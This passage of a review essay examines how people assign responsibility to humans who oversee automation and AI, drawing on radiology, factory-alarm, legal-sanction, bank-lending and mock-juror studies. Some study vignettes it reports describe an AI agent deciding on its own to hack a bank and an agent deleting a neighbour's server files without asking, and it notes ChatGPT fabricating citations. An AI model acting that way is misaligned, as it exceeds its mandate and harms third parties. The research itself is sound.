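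The full stories, which Longin (2023) prints in *The Social Role of AI Advisers*, suggest another reason for the fall. When the equipment is broken, Alex knows about the fault and drives anyway. Some participants may have held him more responsible for driving in fog without it. If so, they rated him less responsible with a working assistant more because he avoided that criticism than because they saw the assistant as an excuse.

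The stories also show why AI help can lower responsibility for a driver and raise it for a radiologist. In both cases the warning creates an expectation that the person will respond. Alex "decides to follow the advice of the AI and brakes", as a careful driver would, and the crash happens anyway, whereas the radiologist decides against a correct warning. The late-handover study fits this explanation too, since Robyn failed to act on the car's signal and participants held Robyn mainly responsible. So does the double-read result, because a radiologist who returns to the scan has responded to the warning, even if unsuccessfully.

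The settings differ in other ways that may matter. Alex had moments to act, while a radiologist can usually look again. Longin and colleagues let participants hold the assistant responsible, whereas the mock jurors judged only the radiologist. A better test would add a version in which Alex ignores the warning. If responsibility depends on how the overseer responds, participants should hold Alex more responsible in that version than when the assistant is broken.

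### Deferring for self-protection

If doctors are judged so harshly for rejecting a correct warning, they have a reason to accept warnings they believe are wrong. Baird told Penn State that this pressure discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients face anxiety, follow-up tests and higher medical bills as a result. In the chest X-ray example, radiologists who always deferred to a flag would order 980 more needless CT scans than those who trusted their own reading, and would find 17 more cancers. That is about 58 needless scans for each extra cancer found, well above the 20 considered worthwhile in the example. But a radiologist who thinks mainly about lawsuits would still order the scans, because the 17 patients might sue over a missed cancer and the other 980 would have little to sue over.

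In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians worried about the legal risk when their own assessment differs from an AI recommendation. This concern may grow as the tools improve. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for failing to use AI that has become standard in their field, which would pressure them to defer to it against their own judgment.

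Little direct evidence shows that fear of lawsuits changes how doctors read scans. In a 2023 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and said which patients needed a follow-up CT. The AI was a sham, and it falsely flagged eight healthy patients. Without AI, the five radiologists in the analysis recommended follow-up for 51.4% of those eight. With the false flags, they recommended it for 80.5% when they believed the AI's results would be deleted and 86.0% when they believed the results would stay in the patient's file.

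The false flags added 29 points when no record would remain. A permanent record of the disagreement added another 5.5 points, or about two of the 40 readings. Most of the deference therefore looks like automation bias rather than self-protection. But the experiment could easily understate the legal motive, because the radiologists knew that nobody could sue them over a research task.

Stating the AI's error rates in court might reduce the pressure to defer to it, but the lung cancer results suggest that doctors can't count on this. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed as well as on how jurors would judge the decision. A doctor who is confident that the advice is dangerous may therefore be legally safer rejecting it.

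*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, with reasons beyond the fact that the system produced it. This is becoming a practical matter in England, where the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. A written reason could suggest to a jury that the radiologist took the warning seriously, which nothing in the single-read story did. Reading twice would do the same but takes longer. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

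Virtual Radiologic, a US company that reads scans remotely, limits the extra work by having radiologists reread only disputed scans. Its chief medical officer told Carey that the company runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report, so that the software can't sway the first reading. If the AI's reading differs from the report, a second radiologist reviews the scan and can send it back to the first, who makes the final decision. A radiologist who still sees nothing has then rejected warnings from both a colleague and the software, and the mock-jury studies did not test how people would judge that.

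## A factory control room: measuring how much the operator could have contributed

An overseer who follows a false alarm may have done nothing wrong if the alarm is almost always right. To tell whether observers judge such a person too harshly, researchers need a benchmark that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed one in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, from causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to the outcome. An operator can have the duties without contributing much, sometimes because the operator lacks the authority to act or can't see what the system is doing. Even an operator with full authority may have little effect on outcomes because the automation is so much more accurate.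 The measure covers only causal responsibility, so it doesn't directly measure blame or duty.

### Influence as leftover uncertainty

The measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible outcomes. If one outcome has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because a guess will usually be right. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In general, if each outcome *z* has probability *p*(*z*), then

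H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here Z is the action that the human and the automation together end up carrying out, considered over many occasions. Douer and Meyer calculate how much of the uncertainty about Z remains for someone who knows everything the automation measured (Y₁ to Yₘ), what it concluded (Yₐ) and which action it selected (Yₛ):

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

The vertical bar means "given". The model has no other source of noise, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The score is 0 if the automation's information completely determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of that information.

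Suppose an alarm sounds half the time, and an operator decides whether to stop a machine. If the operator stops it whenever the alarm sounds and at no other time, H(Z) is 1 bit, but anyone who knows whether the alarm sounded also knows what the operator did. The remaining uncertainty is 0, so the score is 0. Now suppose the operator departs from the alarm at random in one case in ten. The machine still stops half the time, so H(Z) is still 1 bit. Someone who knows whether the alarm sounded can now predict the action with only 90% confidence, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The score is 0.47 ÷ 1 = 0.47.

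This second operator has influence, but it does no good. If the alarm is right 90% of the time, whether it sounds or stays silent, five kinds of operator would score as follows:

| What the operator does | Score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the alarm | 0 | 90% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 10% |
| Departs from it at random, one time in ten | 0.47 | 82% |
| Departs from it only when it is wrong | 0.47 | 100% |
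| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |

The formula measures the operator's unique influence, but not whether the operator used it well. An operator who catches every error gets the same score as one who overrides at random and makes the results worse. An operator who always does the opposite of what the alarm indicates scores zero, because the alarm still predicts every action, even though the operator causes nearly all the mistakes.

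Other measures come closer to evaluating the operator's decisions. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines an action's blameworthiness relative to an alternative, taking into account the expected cost of each, so it would identify the operator who does the opposite. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much useful information decisions contain. In its data, an AI's predictions provided about 65% of the possible value, and people deciding alone provided about 15%. People who could see the predictions reached only 30%, so they influenced the decisions a lot but wasted much of the information the AI offered.

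Douer and Meyer avoid part of the problem by calculating a *theoretical* score, which assumes a rational operator who knows how reliable the automation is and how serious each mistake would be. A *measured* score is based on what a real operator does. The theoretical score is the better benchmark for a missed intervention, because an overseer who approves everything unread has a measured score of zero even if a careful person could have caught many errors.

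In their example of a weapon system that classifies targets, the theoretical score falls below 20% once the automation is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects. It can rise again if the designers and the operator weigh mistakes very differently, because the operator then has reason to distrust even an accurate classification. The score is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or may only abort it, as long as time pressure isn't a factor. In the triage experiments, people likewise held a nurse in the loop about as responsible as one on the loop.

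### An alarm that is almost always right

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel that stores milk in 30 containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and indicates that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk. The operator can instead check by walking to the container, climbing a ladder and looking inside, which takes about 15 minutes.

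Each container runs out 4.8 times a day, so in a working month of 27 days the control room receives about 3,900 correct alarms and one false one. Operators sometimes remember filling a container recently, and they estimated that without the alarm, their own judgment of whether a container was empty would be right 90% of the time. On those figures, an operator would wrongly doubt about 390 of the correct alarms each month. Even when the operator believes the container is full, the alarm is still 99.8% likely to be right.

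A mistaken flush costs an average of 5,040 shekels, and a needless inspection costs 750 shekels in lost production. For a doubtful alarm, the expected loss is about 11 shekels if the operator obeys and 748 if the operator inspects. Inspecting would make sense only if the chance of a false alarm were above 13%. A rational operator should therefore always obey, and the theoretical score is zero.

Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five people who each had a different job at the factory. In the first two incidents, the operator obeyed a false alarm, and in the third, the operator doubted a correct alarm and went to look. The five people rated how properly the operator had acted, from 1 to 5, and how responsible the operator was for the loss, from 0 to 100%.

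| Rater | Obeyed, lost 10,000 shekels | Obeyed, lost 2,000 shekels | Inspected, lost 750 shekels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Low responsibility | Low | Low |
| Shift supervisor | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Quality assurance manager | Full | Partial | Low |
| Chief financial officer | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Production line worker | Full | Full | Responsible |

For the largest loss, four of the five raters held the operator fully responsible although the benchmark was zero. Douer and colleagues call the ratings anecdotal, and with one rater per job, it's impossible to separate the effect of the job from the rater's own views. The operator who served as a rater could have been lenient out of self-interest, or because he knew the alarm, since he defended the decision by citing the alarm's reliability and the large number of alarms each day. The shift supervisor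 presumably knew this too, but in the first incident the supervisor was away from the control room, which gives a supervisor a motive to fault the operator.

The critics' main reason deserves more weight than it gets in the benchmark. They thought the operator should have consulted the supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier, but the calculation includes only flushing and a 15-minute inspection. If a phone call delayed production by one minute and cost 50 shekels, it would be worthwhile once the chance of a false alarm exceeded about 1%. For an ordinary doubtful alarm, the chance is lower than that. But a full container lasts four hours on average, so an alarm half an hour after filling is far more likely to be false. An operator who knew about the filling should have called. It isn't clear from the story that he knew, but the raters did, so hindsight may have made the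 call seem more obvious than it was.

In the third incident, the alarm was right and the operator intervened by mistake, yet most raters thought the operator had acted properly. In the car and radiology experiments, by contrast, people judged wrong overrides more harshly than missed errors. The results may differ because the loss was much smaller here when the operator intervened.

If managers treat operators as these ratings suggest, a cautious operator has reason to inspect every doubtful alarm. That would take about 390 trips a month, or 97 hours of climbing ladders. The delays would cost the factory roughly 290,000 shekels, and the inspections would save about 4,500 shekels of milk and detergent.

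### Judging oneself and judging someone else

Douer and colleagues compare the managers' ratings with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character or choices and overlook their situation. They say an earlier laboratory study also found that people hold others more responsible than themselves, but that study supports the claim less clearly than they suggest.

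Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students sort simulated factory items into intact and defective ones with a computer's help. They concluded from their first experiment that people rated another person's responsibility much like their own. Ratings for another person were 1 to 1.8 points higher on the original seven-point scales, but the gap largely disappeared once the researchers put the answers on a common scale. However, students rated their own responsibility by saying how much they had relied on the system, while for another person they rated whether "a human remains responsible for the classification process", which sounds more like a question about the role. Someone can consistently believe that a worker contributed little and still remains responsible in that sense.

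In the experiment, people also contributed more than they should have when the machine was better than they were. Students who could barely tell the items apart should have scored 12% with an accurate system, but they scored 46%. They would have made better decisions by following the system every time.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022; first published online in 2020) reports a later experiment with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student, the actor, judged from the height of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was defective. The other, the observer, sat behind and watched the rectangles, the alarm, the decisions and the results. Each pair completed 100 trials with a weak alarm and 100 with an accurate one. The actors' own ability to detect defects matched that of the weak alarm. Afterwards, the students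 went to separate places so they couldn't confer, and each rated how much the actor had contributed to the decisions.

| | Weak alarm | Accurate alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Defects the alarm caught | 69% | 87% |
| Intact items it wrongly flagged | 31% | 13% |
| Score of a rational actor | 69% | 12% |
| Actors' measured score | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of themselves (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actor (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

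Observers did not hold actors more responsible overall than actors held themselves. Their ratings were slightly lower than the actors' with the weak alarm and slightly higher with the accurate one. The reliable difference was in how much the ratings changed between alarms. Actors rated their own responsibility 2 points lower with the accurate alarm than with the weak one, but observers rated it only 1.1 points lower. When asked at the end which alarm the actor had relied on more, actors said they had relied much more on the accurate one, while observers thought the difference was small.

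A rough conversion suggests that the actors judged this change more accurately than the observers did. If 1 on the scale means 0% and 7 means 100%, the actors' self-ratings fell by 33 percentage points, close to the 32-point fall in their measured score, while the observers' ratings fell by only 18. But people may not use the scale so evenly, and on this conversion both groups rated the actor's contribution below the measured level. The experiment is therefore evidence that observers underestimate how much a better machine reduces a person's contribution, but not that they overestimate that contribution in general.

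The actors were biased too, rating the weak alarm as worse than themselves although the two were equally accurate. Observers who saw the weak alarm before the accurate one rated it much higher than the actors did (5.0 compared with 3.7). An operator may therefore blame the equipment for errors that an onlooker would blame on the operator. This bias may also partly explain why the drone overseers judged themselves leniently.

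The student observers judged less harshly than the factory's managers, but they had watched 200 trials with immediate feedback and judged the whole series, while the managers judged a single expensive mistake from a short description. The students also rated contribution rather than blame, and nobody was harmed in the trials they watched.

### From the average to a single mistake

An average over many occasions can't show who was responsible on one of them. Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge this in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* and add two measures for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human rather than the system. The second estimates how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the human knew at the time.

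Their example resembles the case of the radiologist who rejects a correct flag. A system flags an item, and based on the flag alone, there is a 72% chance that something is wrong. Based on the human's own observation alone, the chance is 1%. Together, the two sources give 8%. Missing a real problem loses 20 points, a false alarm loses 10, and a correct decision earns 10. The expected value of heeding the flag is 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4, and that of rejecting it is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6. The human rejects the flag, and the problem turns out to be real. By these measures, the human supplied 79% of the information and acted entirely reasonably, since even the better choice here turns out wrong 8% of the time.

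This corrects a serious fault in the average, because someone can now have a large part in a bad outcome without having acted badly. But the reasonableness formula has a technical flaw. If U stands for expected value, then

reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) ÷ e^U(best action)

The reasonableness that the formula assigns to an action depends on the units. Inspecting a container after a doubtful alarm is about 737 shekels worse than obeying. Entering that difference in shekels gives a reasonableness of practically zero, while entering it in thousands of shekels gives 0.48. The formula reliably identifies the best action, but an investigator would have to justify the choice of units before using it to say how unreasonable another action was.

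### Holding the role with almost no influence

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply putting a human in the loop doesn't give that person meaningful influence on the outcome, and that holding operators responsible when they contributed little may be unjust. For example, the factory operator's job is to choose the right response to each alarm, but the best response is always the one the alarm indicates. Managers who call him fully responsible for the lost milk may be thinking of his job, while the benchmark measures only his influence.

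Even so, the managers aren't necessarily mistaken about causes. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) tested how people judge responsibility in simulated semi-autonomous driving. People considered how much each party had contributed, but also how unexpected its action was and what would have happened if it had acted differently. The last of these counts heavily against the factory operator, because the milk would have been saved if he had looked. But as with the unused manual mode, that doesn't show that he chose badly.

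A stronger objection to using the measure as a guide to duty is that an average hides rare chances to prevent a disaster, and some overseers have their jobs because of those chances. Imagine a system that makes a million decisions a year, half of them approvals and half refusals. An overseer corrects one decision in 10,000, and each correction saves a life. The overseer saves 100 people a year but has a score of only about 0.0015. An employer who concluded from this score that the overseer hardly mattered would be badly mistaken.

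This objection applies only partly to the theoretical score, because the costs of mistakes affect what a rational operator does. If flushing a full container did more than about 330,000 shekels of damage, perhaps by injuring someone, it would be better to inspect every doubtful alarm. The operator would then sometimes not follow the alarm, and the score would rise above zero. Once the policy is set, though, the formula gives no more weight to a decision that saves a life than to one that saves a litre of milk.

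It is fair to expect a person to act on a rare chance to intervene only if they can recognise it. Douer and Meyer warn that designers often keep humans in the loop for unexpected events that those humans may be unable to handle. The overseer in the example can evidently tell which decisions are wrong. The factory operator, relying on memory alone, can find the one false alarm only by inspecting hundreds of correct ones. Although their scores are similar, it is reasonable to expect only the overseer to catch the errors.

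The factory operator may still have a duty to monitor. The model assumes that the alarm's reliability stays constant, so someone has to notice if it changes. Each container produces about 130 correct alarms a month. If one container's sensor developed an intermittent fault and also gave three false alarms a month, the chance that a doubtful alarm from that container was false would rise to about 17%, above the 13% at which inspecting becomes worthwhile. So an operator who remembers two ruined batches from the same container has good reason to climb the ladder the next time its alarm seems wrong, even though obeying is still the right policy for the other 29 containers.

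## Generative AI and agents: who was expected to check the output

The factory operator had to hold up production and climb a ladder to check a doubtful alarm. Checking the work of generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, is often much easier because the user can review the output before anyone relies on it. An overseer who misses an error therefore has less of an excuse, and blame depends more on whether checking was that person's job. Some professions had settled who must check the work long before the software existed. Who should check is much less clear when an employee and an AI assess loans together, or when an AI agent carries out a task in many steps while its user is out shopping.

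### Citations that nobody looked up

In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500. She had used AI to draft much or all of a reply brief, and the case law did not support some of the brief's quotations, citations and claims. The court faulted her for failing to verify the content and for not being forthcoming when it asked her to explain, so the fine covers more than the failure to check.

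Both obligation and capacity are easy to establish in such a case, because lawyers must know that the cases they cite exist and can look them up. In an appeal described in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, ChatGPT had invented seven citations. The Tenth Circuit said lawyers have a "fundamental duty to the court" to confirm that cited cases exist, and it sanctioned the lawyer for recklessness, which doesn't require an intention to mislead. According to the Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026), a California appeal court held that lawyers must check every authority personally and can't delegate the task. *A Ceaseless Struggle*, a commentary from the US think tank AEI, quotes a Sixth Circuit ruling that the underlying duties apply "no matter the tools attorneys use".

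Courts have begun to expect even lawyers who never used the software to check its output. The ABA Journal reports a September 2025 appeal in which the court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, because the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications. Those lawyers seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court raised the matter.

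How much time an overseer had to check the output may affect the penalty more than the duty to check. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Either the late arrival or his candour could explain why he paid nothing.

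### A colleague's faulty spreadsheet

Most office work has no rule this explicit about checking AI output, but many people who use AI at work seem to have set one for themselves. In interviews for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), participants from small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria described routinely checking AI-assisted work before using or sharing it. One partner in a legal services firm would not rely on ChatGPT for legal research without a commitment that it checks its information against parliamentary reports. These interviews show what people expect of themselves, which may differ from what their colleagues expect of them.

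Magni and Tang (2026), in *The Bot Made Me Do It*, tested colleagues' reactions with 341 business students in Singapore. Each student imagined preparing slides from a spreadsheet supplied by a co-worker, Alex. Half read that Alex had used ChatGPT to help with the calculations, and the other half read that a friend had helped. The spreadsheet was either correct or full of obvious mistakes, such as misspelled months and unrealistic values. The students calculated financial ratios from it, which would expose any faulty figures, and then rated Alex.

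They considered Alex more responsible for the outcome with ChatGPT's help (5.20) than with the friend's (4.87), a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. These averages cover both correct and faulty spreadsheets, and the mistakes made no reliable difference to the ratings, so the extra responsibility doesn't seem to be a reaction to them. It is what we would expect if people believe that using AI brings a duty to check, since that duty exists whether or not anything is wrong.

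Magni and Tang argued for this duty but didn't measure it, because they never asked the students whether Alex should have checked the formulas. The students may instead have assigned some responsibility to the friend, which is harder to do with software. A version in which Alex worked alone would help separate these explanations.

The added penalty for using AI was also small. A faulty spreadsheet lowered the students' evaluation of Alex by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, and using AI added only about 0.1 points to that penalty through its link with responsibility. That link is also a correlation, because the researchers measured responsibility but didn't vary it.

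### A lending error with no known author

The students knew that Alex had supplied the spreadsheet, but participants in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) were not told whose work contained the mistake. The paper reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. In the scenario, a team of two at a bank assesses loan applications, and an audit then finds that the team made a mistake. The team is either two people or a person and an AI. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 was an even split and higher numbers meant more responsibility for the person in question. Some participants imagined being that person, and others judged an employee.

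| Study and mistake | Person judged | Beside an AI | Beside another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: falsified financial information | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: loans that clients couldn't repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

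The human's share was 7 to 13 points larger when they worked with an AI. (The study's overview gives the largest gap as 14 points, but its statistical tests fit 13.) The gap was about as large when people judged themselves as when they judged somebody else, and about as large for a clerical error as for falsified records. Avery's bail experiments found a similar gap, with a judge's share of the fault about 9 points larger when the adviser was an AI.

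The researchers did not preregister the studies, so they had not publicly committed to a hypothesis and analysis beforehand. The first study's result (*p* = .036) would be weak evidence alone, but the later three found larger and much clearer effects in the same direction, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the pattern.

Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people take on responsibility when they work with an AI. The slider can't establish this, because participants used it to divide a fixed total. In the two-driver car experiments, for example, the human overseer's share of the combined ratings was 50% beside a human driver and 56% beside a machine, although the overseer's own rating was slightly lower beside the machine. The bank employee's larger share could likewise mean only that participants held the AI less responsible than they would hold a colleague. Two of the three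 questions in the later studies also went beyond responsibility. One asked who should take most of the punishment, although a bank has no obvious way to punish software.

To explain the effect, the researchers asked in Study 2 which team member had more freedom to plan the work and make decisions without consulting anyone. The human's autonomy score was 17.6 points higher beside an AI than beside a colleague, and each extra point was associated with 0.30 points more responsibility. Autonomy therefore accounts for about 5.3 points (17.6 × 0.30) of the 12.2-point average rise in responsibility in that study, leaving more than half unexplained. A threat to people's self-worth, which the researchers tested in Study 3, didn't explain it.

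In Study 4, participants thought an AI was much less able than a colleague to tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans, but these ratings of mind didn't reliably predict how they divided responsibility. This counts against Avery's suggestion that people fault the human because the machine lacks moral capacity. However, the way the study measured autonomy and mind slightly favours autonomy as a predictor. Participants rated autonomy immediately after responsibility and on the same kind of slider, so some may have repeated their answer. They rated mind on a seven-point scale, and only for the teammate.

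None of the stories describes checking the AI as part of the employee's job. Nyilasy and colleagues think readers assume it was, because they know that people are usually in charge of software at work. If so, participants inferred a duty from the presence of an AI, as they may have inferred one from Hank's override. A version in which the AI reviews the employee's decisions would test this. The employee's share should fall if people judge by who had the duty to check, but not if they simply find it hard to hold software responsible.

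### Who set the goal and who chose the means

A story about an AI agent can make clear who made the harmful decision. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses stories in which the hacking of a bank costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars. In the first, a user called Henry asks an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides by itself to break into accounts. Other versions vary who sets the goal and who chooses the means. In one, Henry explicitly orders the break-in. In another, he only tells the AI about his political ambitions and his wish for funds, and the AI starts seeking money and influence on its own. Others swap the roles, so that an AI gives the instruction and Henry does the hacking.

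Participants rated how much each party had caused the harm and how much blame it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100. About 50 to 85 people judged each version.

| What happened | Henry: cause | AI: cause | Henry: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Henry asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
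| AI orders the hack, Henry carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, Henry decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

Henry's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the means, but it didn't fall further when the AI also chose the goal. People apparently care much more about who decided to do the harmful thing than about who first wanted money, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. Henry still received 49 points of blame when he only told an AI about his plans.

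These results seem to conflict with the lending studies, where the human had the larger share in most comparisons. One reason is that the AI "took the initiative" in Henry's story, while the lending stories don't specify who was at fault and participants appear to assume it was the human. Another is that the bank employee has a job to do, while Henry is an ordinary user with no assigned duty.

The two sets of results agree when we compare a human and an AI in the same position. When someone asked for money and the recipient of the request decided to hack a bank, people gave a human hacker 94 points of blame and an AI hacker 74. They gave the requester 50 points if human and 26 if an AI. For the same conduct, people blamed the human at least 20 points more. This fits the lending studies but not Franklin and colleagues' finding that people blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for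 the same mistake in difficult situations.

Another version comes close to a missed intervention. Henry again asks for money, but then leaves the AI running while he goes grocery shopping. The developer has skipped security tests that could have anticipated the failure, and says it expects users to provide "continuous and attentive oversight", which might have detected the hacking in time. Participants gave the developer 82 points for blame, the AI 68 and Henry only 36. Henry's score was 13 points lower than in the version without a developer, although he now had a duty to monitor the AI and had neglected it.

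Other explanations fit this result at least as well as the idea that people ignore a user's duty to watch an agent. The story adds a developer who is clearly at fault. That developer also makes the claim that users must watch continuously, and has an obvious interest in making it. Participants may have thought that nobody should have to watch a consumer product constantly. By contrast, in the study by Copp and colleagues, the stated duty that raised the driver's responsibility came from an employer and applied to a professional.

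Ratings of Henry's blame also depend on details that shouldn't matter. In another study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that carries out the plan. Henry made the same vague request, but his blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the separate scales let participants blame him as much as before. Giving participants more parties to blame may reduce the blame on a user whose own part is small. Splitting the AI in two had no such effect when Henry ordered the hack. The participants in the later studies were also eight or nine years older on average, which makes comparisons between studies less reliable. To measure the effect of the duty itself, the researchers would need a version with the same negligent developer in which Henry stays and watches the screen.

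### When jurors can't fault the machine

Most of Carro and Lagnado's participants put much of the blame on the AI. A US court can't do that, because under current law an AI isn't a legal person and so can't be a defendant or pay damages. In a preregistered study, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues examined whom jurors blame when they have to assign that blame to someone else.

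The 199 participants were US residents with at least a bachelor's degree. They first learned a simplified legal test, under which someone is at fault if their lack of reasonable care led to the harm and made it foreseeable. Each then read two of four stories in which somebody loses $100,000 after another person uses generative AI. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI, and the company that developed and deployed it. In a second round, they divided the fault again, excluding the AI. In the third, they learned how the law would convert their percentages into money, and could change their answers while a calculator showed the result.

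Unusually for research in this area, participants also answered questions about duty. They read one-line descriptions of each party and said whether it should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. These are the obligation and capacity steps in Malle and colleagues' account of blame. Participants' answers predicted the order of fault fairly well. Among parties who had caused the harm unintentionally, one with more of these two factors received at least as much fault as one with fewer in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the percentages were shuffled between the parties. However, the descriptions practically gave participants the answers, so the study shows more about how people use a duty when assigning fault than about how they recognise one.

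In the story most like a failure of oversight, a restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password to a server and asks it to fix his slow website. Without asking, the agent frees up space by deleting old files, most of which belong to a neighbour's shop. According to the descriptions, only the neighbour had a duty to prevent this, because he had promised to manage the server properly. He had also ignored advice to make backups. In the second round, participants gave him 41% of the fault on average, although he was the victim. One participant had earlier given the AI 65% because it deleted the data "without checking with anyone first", which in effect placed the duty to check on the agent.

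Only 36% of participants faulted the AI in either of their two stories, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants gave an AI that merely followed orders 47 points for blame. The legal training may explain the difference, since it is odd to ask whether software took reasonable care. The difference may also have arisen because participants had to divide a fixed total.

When they did fault the AI, part of that fault often ended up with the user or the victim. Three participants happened to give the same first answer about a leaked manuscript, and they show the main possibilities:

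| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer: deployer absorbs the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer: everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer: victim and user absorb it | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the law reduces damages by the victim's own share of fault, the last juror's change costs the author $15,000.

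Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways across the 97 answers that had faulted the AI. The first measure assumes that the deployer should absorb the AI's entire share of the blame, and by that standard blame leaked to the victim or the user in 73% of answers. The second allows everyone's share to grow in proportion, and by that standard it leaked in 27%. Many people would dispute that the deployer should absorb the AI's entire share when a user has been careless. The second measure is better evidence that removing the AI changes how jurors see the people involved, though some jurors may have changed their minds for other reasons.

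The third round tested whether jurors adjust their findings when the law would leave a victim unpaid. Under *contributory negligence*, a victim with any fault receives nothing. A milder rule bars victims only if they have at least 50% of the fault. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault, which matters when the other defendant has no money. A modified version applies this only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. A sympathetic juror could help the victim by moving a percentage across the threshold. The study's published figures show how many answers started near the threshold, on the side worse for the victim, and how many of those then crossed it.

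| Rule | Answers within reach | Moved across in the victim's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars the victim | 14 | 1 |
| 50% fault bars the victim | 27 | 3 |
| Deployer with any fault can owe the whole award | 58 | 2 |
| Deployer with 51% can owe the whole award | 38 | 2 |

Where the rule would have left the victim with nothing, 4 of the 41 answers close to a threshold moved. Among all answers, at any distance from a threshold, 10 of 258 under these rules crossed in one direction or the other, compared with 3 of 131 under rules without a threshold. The pooled analysis found a shift of 3.9 percentage points in victims' favour (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a reliable effect.

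The few jurors who crossed the threshold and gave reasons didn't mention the rule or the money. One lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated the same reasons as before. Another raised a deployer's share from 10% to 51% by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the data would be safe, which isn't in the story. Such new assumptions resemble the blame validation Alicke describes, except that here the wish to compensate somebody comes first.

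The design may understate how willing real jurors would be to make the deployer pay. Participants saw their previous answers in each round, which encourages consistency. They also didn't know whether the user could pay, so they had little reason to turn to the deployer for money.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect the full award from a careless deployer even if jurors had shifted some of the AI's fault to a user with no money. The rule wouldn't help in the 23 of 97 answers where the fault shifted only to the victim, because the law would still deduct the victim's own share.

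## What courts and road laws have required of human drivers

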